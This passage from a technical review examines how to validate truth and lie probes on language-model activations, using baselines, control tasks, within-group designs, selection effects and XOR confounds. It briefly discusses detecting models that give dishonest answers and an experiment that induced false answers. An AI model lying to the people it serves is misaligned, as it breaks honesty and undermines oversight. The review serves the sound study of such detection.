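Outscoring a text baseline is evidence that a probe doesn't rely only on the cues in that baseline, provided the baseline could make good use of them. The probe may still rely on subtler cues. DRIFT's lead of 0.144 over text similarity on HaluBench passed the paper's test for a valid result, even though length and the other surface cues predict the labels on most of the dataset almost perfectly. On TruthfulQA, SAPLMA beats text similarity by 0.06 but beats the six cues by only about 0.04, and those two scores come from slightly different sets of questions.

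### Measuring what activations add to a baseline

A more informative approach is to combine the probe with the baseline. Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021), in *Conditional probing*, contrast two calculations. Let B be the baseline's input and x the activation. The usual comparison is

performance(x) − performance(B).

Conditional probing instead trains one classifier on B and x together and another on B alone, and calculates

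performance(B and x) − performance(B).

The two calculations can disagree when the representation x lacks information that the baseline B has. Hewitt and colleagues imagine a representation that encodes a word's part of speech only when the word is ambiguous, as with "love", which can be a noun or a verb. Most words are unambiguous, so this representation would score below a baseline given only the word, and the first calculation would be negative. The second would be positive, because the representation has information about ambiguous words that the baseline lacks.

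They tested this on ELMo, an older language model with two layers above its word embeddings. Subtracting the score of a word-embedding baseline suggested that the first layer held 0.20 bits of information about part of speech beyond the embeddings, and the second 0.16. Conditional probing gave 0.22 and 0.20. Much of the information that the second layer appeared to lose was therefore already in the word embeddings.

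The same may have happened with Kirin's logic puzzles. The probe only equalled the baseline, but combining the two gave a higher AUROC, although the interval for the gain included zero.

For TruthfulQA, a researcher could set B to the six surface cues and train a logistic regression on B and the activations together. A gain over B alone would show that the activations add something this classifier can't get from the six cues. That could still be a surface cue, such as a curved relationship with length, which a linear classifier can't detect from the word count. Including length bands in B would account for this. A regularisation penalty can also stop the classifier from making full use of B when the input includes thousands of activation values. The researcher should also check that adding the activations doesn't lower performance through overfitting.

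### Control tasks with random labels

Another common control tests whether a probe can memorise arbitrary labels. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) gave each word in the vocabulary a random part of speech and kept it the same wherever the word appeared. A probe can predict these labels only by identifying the word and remembering its label. They define selectivity as accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on this control task.

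On the first layer of ELMo, a linear probe had an accuracy of 97.2% on real parts of speech and 71.2% on random ones, so its selectivity, the difference between the two, was 26.0 points. A neural network with one hidden layer scored 97.3% and 92.8%, for a selectivity of 4.5 points. The network did about as well as the linear probe on the real task but was much better at memorising.

The control depends on words that appear in both the training and test data. If every statement gets an independent random label, memorising the training labels doesn't help on new statements, and even a very flexible probe will score about 50%. For the city statements, a closer equivalent would be to give each city a random label and split the statements about each city between the training and test data.

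Selectivity doesn't reveal whether surface cues predict the real labels. A classifier that used only answer length would do well on HaluEval but score at chance on random labels unrelated to length, so it would look highly selective. The review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) says high selectivity indicates that the representation genuinely encodes the target property, but this doesn't follow when length or negation predicts the label.

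Researchers also disagree about what the control measures. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that the control task always gives a word such as "love" the same label, although in real language it can be a noun or a verb. The control task therefore rewards memorisation and differs greatly from the real task. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found that a probe based on prompting scored 74.48% on randomly assigned part-of-speech labels, which made it look the least selective of the probes tested, although the paper's other results suggested the opposite. The paper questions the assumption that accuracy on random labels must come from the probe alone, since the representation may also make those labels easier to learn.

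Memorisation is less of a concern when the probe is a difference between two averages and the researcher tests it on a separate dataset. For probes of this kind, *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt* (2026) uses directions derived from random labels and directions chosen at random as controls. These controls show how high a probe can score by chance, but a probe that detects answer length would score higher than both on HaluEval.

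## What within-group designs cost

Comparing true and false examples only within groups makes a probe's score easier to interpret, but it leaves fewer examples to compare and can remove part of the truth signal. Training on heavily controlled datasets can also produce probes that work only on very similar examples.

### Fewer examples to compare

In the two-topic example, topic A has 80 true and 20 false statements, and topic B has the reverse. To balance the topics by discarding statements, a researcher keeps 20 true and 20 false ones in each, or 80 of the original 200. (The figures in this subsection are calculations, not experimental results.)

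Researchers can often avoid discarding any statements. Within-group AUROC can use every statement, since it compares all 80 × 20 = 1,600 true-false pairs in each topic. For training, they can give more weight to statements with the rarer label in each topic. The difference between an average over 80 statements and an average over 20 is about as precise as the difference between two averages over 32 each. Weighting therefore gives the precision of about 64 balanced statements per topic, or 128 in total, compared with the 80 that remain after discarding.

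Controlling for several features at once requires more statements. Crossing five topics, four templates and ten length bands makes 200 cells, so 1,000 statements leave an average of five per cell. If statements fall into cells at random and half are true, about 31 cells will contain no true-false pair. If 90% are true, about 122 will contain none. Even in the balanced case, only about 1,250 of the 250,000 possible true-false pairs come from the same cell.

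An option that needs less data is to assume that the effects of topic, template and length on a score add up. A regression then estimates 17 numbers instead of 200 cell averages, but it will miss any effect that appears only in one combination, such as a template that affects scores differently for one topic. It also helps to check first how much the share of true statements varies with each feature, because crossing a feature that barely predicts the label uses up data and removes little bias.

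### Less precise scores

Kirin's probe ranked 74% of 73 same-question pairs correctly. If the pairs were independent, the standard error would be

√(0.74 × 0.26 / 73) ≈ 0.051,

or about five percentage points. By the same calculation, a standard error of two points needs about 480 pairs, and one point needs about 1,900. To have an 80% chance of distinguishing a true rate of 55% from chance at the usual 5% significance level, a researcher needs about 780 pairs. Pairs that share answers or questions usually provide less information, so these numbers are minimums.

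Same-question pairs also become rarer as models improve. Kirin reports that Ouro-RLTT answers GSM8K problems correctly 95% of the time. If a model had a 95% chance of success on every problem and tried each one four times, only 19% of the problems would have both a correct and an incorrect answer. Real problems vary in difficulty, which lowers the share further. Collecting 480 such problems would therefore mean trying at least 2,500, with at least 10,000 attempts in total.

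The remaining questions are also atypical, because the model gets each of them right only some of the time. If a model has learned a popular misconception, it may give the same false answer at every attempt. The question then contributes no pairs, even though an error detector would be especially useful there. The researcher could write a true answer for comparison, but then the two answers would differ in who wrote them as well as in whether they are true.

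### When a control removes part of the signal

Suppose, as in the two-topic example, that a model is highly confident about 80 of 100 true statements and 20 of 100 false ones. A probe that detects only confidence has an AUROC of 0.80 on the pooled statements, but 0.50 when the researcher compares only statements with the same level of confidence. How to interpret this drop depends on why confidence and truth are correlated.

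In one account, confidence is a confound:

facts about the world → the statement is true

facts about the world → people often write the statement → the model is confident → activation

If the probe is detecting how familiar a statement is, it would also give a high score to a misconception that people often repeat. Holding confidence fixed removes a misleading cue.

In the other account, confidence is part of how the model represents truth:

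content of the statement → the model's assessment of its truth → the model is confident → activation

Here the model's assessment affects the probed activation through confidence. Holding confidence fixed blocks that effect, so a score of 0.5 would mean that the researcher had removed the signal they were looking for, which statisticians call over-control. Both accounts can produce the same scores, so choosing between them requires other evidence.

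The same problem arises with likelihood. Von Klinski and colleagues treat it as a possible confound, but also say it should correlate with truth because developers train models to be honest, which makes true answers more likely. If so, likelihood is partly a result of the model's assessment. They say compliance should correlate with truth for a similar reason, because a dishonest answer breaks the principle of honesty that the model learned in training. A probe that ignores compliance might therefore lose part of what distinguishes a lie inside the model.

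Difficulty can also come from either a question's subject or a gap in the model's knowledge. A probe that flags every question about medieval law is using the subject, and a text classifier could do the same. But if the model never learned the answer, its activations may reflect that gap. Holding difficulty fixed, as measured by the model's own success rate, removes both kinds of information.

Some evidence suggests that confidence and correctness are partly separate inside models. *Are LLM Uncertainty and Correctness Encoded by the Same Features?* (2026) used sparse autoencoders, which break activations into individual features, and sorted the features by whether they tracked uncertainty, incorrect answers or both. Some tracked incorrect answers but not uncertainty, so controlling for confidence does not necessarily remove all information about correctness. However, suppressing these features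 had no measurable effect on accuracy, whereas suppressing those that tracked only uncertainty severely reduced it. A probe that passes a strict confidence control may therefore be detecting information that has little effect on the model's answers.

Topic, template and prompt are safer to control for because they are fixed before the model processes a statement, so they can't result from its assessment of that statement. Confidence, likelihood and the length of a freely written answer can result from that assessment. For these features, it is better to report the score both with and without the control, and to run an experiment that changes the feature directly, as von Klinski and colleagues did when they used earlier false answers to make the next false answer more likely.

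### Selection that creates a false association

A control can also create a confound. Suppose a dataset has 400 answers, with 100 in each combination of true or false and long or short, so that length is unrelated to truth. Raters find an answer convincing if it is true, long or both, and the researcher keeps only the convincing ones. This removes the 100 short false answers. Every remaining false answer is long, but half the true ones are short. Predicting truth by ranking short answers above long ones now gives an AUROC of 0.75, up from 0.5 before the selection.

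Grouping the answers by rating has the same effect as discarding the unconvincing ones. The unconvincing group contains only false answers, so it has no true-false pairs, and the within-group AUROC comes entirely from the convincing group and is also 0.75. The pooled AUROC of 0.5 was correct, since length doesn't predict truth across all the answers. Grouping creates a link between them because the rating depends on both truth and length. A short answer in the convincing group must be true, because its length could not have convinced the raters.

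Ordinary data cleaning can introduce this kind of selection. Kirin left out about a quarter of its logic answers because they had no readable final answer, usually because the model ran out of tokens on problems with longer proofs. Whether an attempt finishes probably depends on both the problem and how the reasoning goes, so the surviving attempts at hard problems may be unusually direct. There is no evidence that this distorted Kirin's results, but the token limit can have a large effect. On GSM8K, 60.6% of all answers counted as correct with a limit of 224 tokens, while 94.2% of readable answers did with a limit of 448.

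A researcher can reduce the risk by filtering whole questions instead of single answers, and by basing the filter on information available before the model answers. It also helps to report how the filter changed the share of true answers and their average length.

### Minimal pairs and narrow rules

In a minimal pair, the true and false versions differ by as little as possible. This removes many surface cues, but a classifier trained on such pairs may learn only the feature that the writer edited. Most of the evidence for this risk comes from research on counterfactually augmented data, in which people make small edits to training examples to change the correct label.

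Joshi and He (2021), in *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data*, studied this with natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it or does neither. In their example, the first sentence describes two children eating pizza, and the second says "the two children" are eating something. An editor then changes "eating" to "drinking" in the second sentence to create a contradiction. Every other word appears equally often with both labels, so a simple word-based classifier would learn to use only the verb. It would then miss the contradiction if the editor changed "two" to "three" instead.

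Joshi and He also proved a version of this for a linear model. If editors change only some of the features that determine the label, the unedited ones stop predicting the label in the combined data, so the model treats them like irrelevant cues. Let a be the share of the useful signal that the edited features carry, measured by squared distance between the class averages. They state that training on the edited data is worse than training on the original if a is below about 0.77, but working through their equations gives a threshold of 0.5, since the error is (1 − a) / (2(1 + a)) with the edits and 1/6 without them.

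The experiments used RoBERTa, an older language model, fine-tuned on 1,400 examples at a time. The edited sets had 700 original examples and one edited version of each, and the baseline had 1,400 ordinary examples. The table gives accuracy averaged over five runs, with one column for each kind of edit in the test data.

| Training data | Words replaced | Words inserted | Number words changed | Negation changed |
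|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary examples | 75.2% | 74.9% | 74.4% | 69.3% |
| Words replaced | 79.7% | 68.6% | 69.9% | 66.0% |
| Words inserted | 67.8% | 79.3% | 66.3% | 55.0% |
| Phrases replaced | 77.1% | 76.4% | 71.3% | 66.8% |

Models trained on replaced or inserted words did better than the baseline on their own kind of edit and worse on the other kinds shown. Training on inserted words lowered accuracy on negation by 14 points. Training on replaced phrases did less harm, probably because that category covers more kinds of change.

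Results were better on BoolQ, a set of yes/no questions. Replacing words there raised accuracy on changed number words from 61% to 71%. But only 683 of the 9,427 training examples were edited, so the models still trained mostly on ordinary data.

Two further results suggest that variety matters more than quantity. When Joshi and He included more kinds of edit while keeping the number of examples fixed, accuracy on a different inference dataset rose. When they added more edited data without controlling its variety, it outperformed ordinary data only up to about 2,000 examples. The edits also strengthened an existing link between negation words and contradiction, because editors often created contradictions by adding words such as "not". On test examples where a negation word did not signal a contradiction, models trained on edited data scored 49.6% and 55.7%, while the baseline scored 57.5%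 and 63.3%.

An earlier study, *Counterfactually-Augmented SNLI Training Data Does Not Yield Better Generalization Than Unaugmented Data* (2020), had also found that training on edited examples had no advantage over training on the same amount of ordinary data. It still recommended edited examples for testing models, because each one checks a specific ability. *NeuroCounterfactuals* (2022) relaxed the requirement that edits be minimal, using a language model to generate looser rewrites of film reviews with the opposite sentiment. On most test sets from other sources, training on these rewrites worked better than training on people's minimal edits, but the human edits were still better for learning to classify other human edits.

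These studies fine-tuned whole models, whereas a truth probe leaves the model unchanged, so the size of the effect may differ. Marks and Tegmark's number-comparison probes worked well on Spanish translations, so probes trained on narrow templates can generalise. However, a probe based on the difference between the true and false averages has the same weakness as the word-based classifier, because anything identical in the two versions cancels. If the false city statements always have a wrong country, the probe may learn how the model represents a mismatched country. It would fail in the same way if the model's truth features were specific to one topic. Researchers can reduce the risk by changing the city in some pairs, the country in others and the verb or a number in the rest.

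### Text unlike the pre-training data

Template statements are also simple, tidy and often similar to the model's training text. Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, tested whether models still separate true from false when text is less familiar. They altered statements with typos, stray punctuation, unusual word order, negation, and translation into French and Spanish. They measured familiarity by perplexity, which is higher for less predictable text. For OLMo, whose training data is public, perplexity was closely related to how often a statement's word sequences appeared in that data.

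They trained new probes on each altered version instead of reusing probes from the original text, so a low score can't come from a probe that failed to transfer. With Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on Azaria and Mitchell's statements, a linear probe, a small neural network and a method based on the model's own true/false answers all started with an AUROC of at least 0.96. All three scores fell as perplexity rose. The neural network's score also fell on three question-answering datasets, and on questions the model normally answered correctly.

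The direction of this trend is clearer than its size. Haller and colleagues summarise it with a standardised slope, but a fully standardised slope with one predictor must lie between −1 and 1, and some of their values fall outside that range, such as −1.76 for the MMLU benchmark. Larger models did not obviously decline less. Among the models they compared, Llama 3.1 70B had one of the steepest declines, and Gemma-3 4B had the shallowest.

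Two kinds of alteration did not follow the trend. Translation hardly changed perplexity but greatly reduced the AUROC. Negation changed neither perplexity nor the neural probe's AUROC, which helps explain Levinstein and Herrmann's result. Their probes failed on negated statements because of what they had learned from affirmative ones, not because the activations lacked information about truth.

Haller and colleagues conclude that the models' knowledge is tied to the surface form of statements. Some of the decline may instead occur because the original labels no longer fit the altered statements. A typo in a city's name can make it unclear which city the statement is about, and machine translation can change a statement's meaning. Haller and colleagues acknowledge that some of the alterations are unnatural, and that reliable paraphrases, which would be a better test, are hard to generate automatically.

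Some controls rewrite the text, for example by repeating "Note:" to lengthen a prompt or rewording a false answer to reverse its surface cues. These changes remove a confound but also make the text stranger, so if the score then falls, the unusual text may be responsible. Researchers can check this by making equally unusual changes that leave the confound in place and measuring how far those lower the score.

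### When truth interacts with a confound

Holding a confound at one level can fail to prevent a probe from using it if the model also encodes the exclusive or (XOR) of truth and the confound. XOR is "yes" when exactly one of two things holds.

| Statement is true | Confound is present | Truth XOR confound |
|---|---|---|
| No | No | No |
| Yes | No | Yes |
| No | Yes | Yes |
| Yes | Yes | No |

In the first two rows, the last column matches truth exactly, so a probe trained only on examples without the confound can use either one. In the last two rows, the last column is the opposite of truth, so the probe may fail on examples with the confound, even though the confound couldn't predict the label during training.

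How badly the probe fails depends on how strongly the model encodes each feature. Bürger and colleagues' model covers this case if we replace polarity with c, which is 1 if the confound is absent and −1 if it is present:

x ≈ m + t g + t c h,

Here h is the XOR direction, and g is defined as before. A probe trained on statements without the confound learns g + h. If g and h are perpendicular, the gap between its scores for true and false statements is proportional to |g|² + |h|² on statements without the confound and |g|² − |h|² on statements with it. If h is half as long as g, the confound reduces the gap to 60% of its original size. If they are equally long, the confound eliminates the gap, and if h is longer, the confound makes the probe rank false statements above true ones.

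Training a separate probe at each level would not reveal this, because one would learn g + h and the other g − h, and both would score well. Centring doesn't remove the XOR term or truth features specific to one topic. Training on equal numbers of examples from both levels does remove the XOR term, because it averages out, but researchers can vary only the features they have thought of.

*What's up with LLMs representing XORs of arbitrary features?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, tested whether models encode the XOR of two features (whether exactly one of them is present) even when they have no obvious use for it. The experiment placed "Alice:" before half of the city statements and their negations, and "Bob:" before the rest. A linear probe on LLaMA-2-13B's activations could tell almost perfectly whether exactly one of "Alice" and "not" was present. If models encoded every XOR as strongly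 as truth, truth probes would fail after almost any change in the data. But a truth probe trained on the "Alice" statements worked well on the "Bob" statements, so the XOR of truth and the speaker's name must be much weaker than truth, at least in this test. Transfer from affirmative to negated statements was less reliable.

The baseline for XOR accuracy should be 75% rather than 50%, because a probe that detects whether at least one of the two features is present agrees with XOR in three of the four combinations. When the post's experiment shuffled the weights of LLaMA-2-13B, the XOR probe did no better than 75%, so its earlier success depended on something the model had learned. One commenter tried a similar test on a different model, using product reviews labeled "Alice" or "Bob". Probes for the name and the sentiment each exceeded 90%, but the XOR probe reached at most 75%. The commenter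 described this as a low-confidence result.

Commenters also disagreed about why XOR was detectable. One suggested that interference could explain it. If the model represents "not" slightly differently when "Alice" is present, a probe can pick up the difference even though the model never computes XOR itself. Another argued that combining other features with "not" is often useful, and that the model should encode basic features more strongly than combinations because basic features are more useful for predicting text.

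In *Compressed Computation*, Newgas (2025) trained a small network to detect when any two of 100 inputs were both active. Its neurons responded to each pair of inputs in four different ways. A weighted sum of these responses can reproduce any truth table for that pair, so XOR can become readable as a by-product. In Newgas's simplified example, the calculated weights for reading out XOR are about twice as large as those for reading out one input. Probe training usually penalises large weights, so probes should favour the simple feature when both fit the training data. This could explain why truth probes often generalise better than the strongest version of the XOR argument predicts.

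### Choosing a design by purpose

Whether a within-group design is worth its drawbacks depends on what the probe is for. A detector that flags doubtful answers for human review can legitimately use differences between groups. In the two-topic example, flagging everything on topic B catches 80 of the 100 false statements and raises 20 false alarms. But this works only while the topics keep their error rates. If the rates swapped, the same rule would catch 20 false statements and raise 80 false alarms. The rule also doesn't help someone who asks only about topic B, because it flags every answer they get.

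*Representation in large language models* (2025) similarly argues, in response to Levinstein and Herrmann, that a successful probe still shows that the activations carry information correlated with the target, and that not every correlation is spurious. Such a correlation is enough for many practical uses, but claiming that a model represents truth itself requires ruling out the correlates.

| Purpose | Suitable design | Main score |
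|---|---|---|
| Flag doubtful answers in ordinary use | Data with the same mix of questions as in use, split by question | Pooled AUROC and false alarms at the chosen threshold, compared with a text-only baseline |
| Choose between answers to one question | Several answers sampled for each question | Within-question AUROC |
| Detect lies under new instructions | Truth crossed with the prompt, with some prompts left out of training | Lowest AUROC on the prompts left out |
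| Show that activations add to known cues | Matched or crossed data | Within-group gain from adding activations to a baseline |
| Show that a model represents truth generally | Crossed data with several topics and kinds of edit | Within-group AUROC at confound levels left out of training, plus the effect of changing the activations |

A high score isn't enough for the last purpose, because a linear probe can succeed even on activations from an untrained network. *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?* (Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt, 2026) showed this in a simulation with two hidden quantities. A linear probe could recover both quantities almost perfectly from a network with random weights if the network had about 100 neurons or more. The inputs had already passed through 256 random wave functions, which gave the probe many combinations to use. This may be why the result differs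 from the one for LLaMA with shuffled weights.

Kutluozen and colleagues therefore also ran the prediction in reverse, measuring how much of the variation in the activations the two quantities could explain. The share was about 20% in the random network and 99% in a network trained to output the quantities, with a penalty on large weights. They applied the test to vision models, not language models. A small share would not be surprising for truth, since a statement's activations also encode its topic and wording. They also trained probes under one condition and tested them under another. This test is easier to apply to truth probes, and it would also detect a probe that had learned truth XOR the condition.
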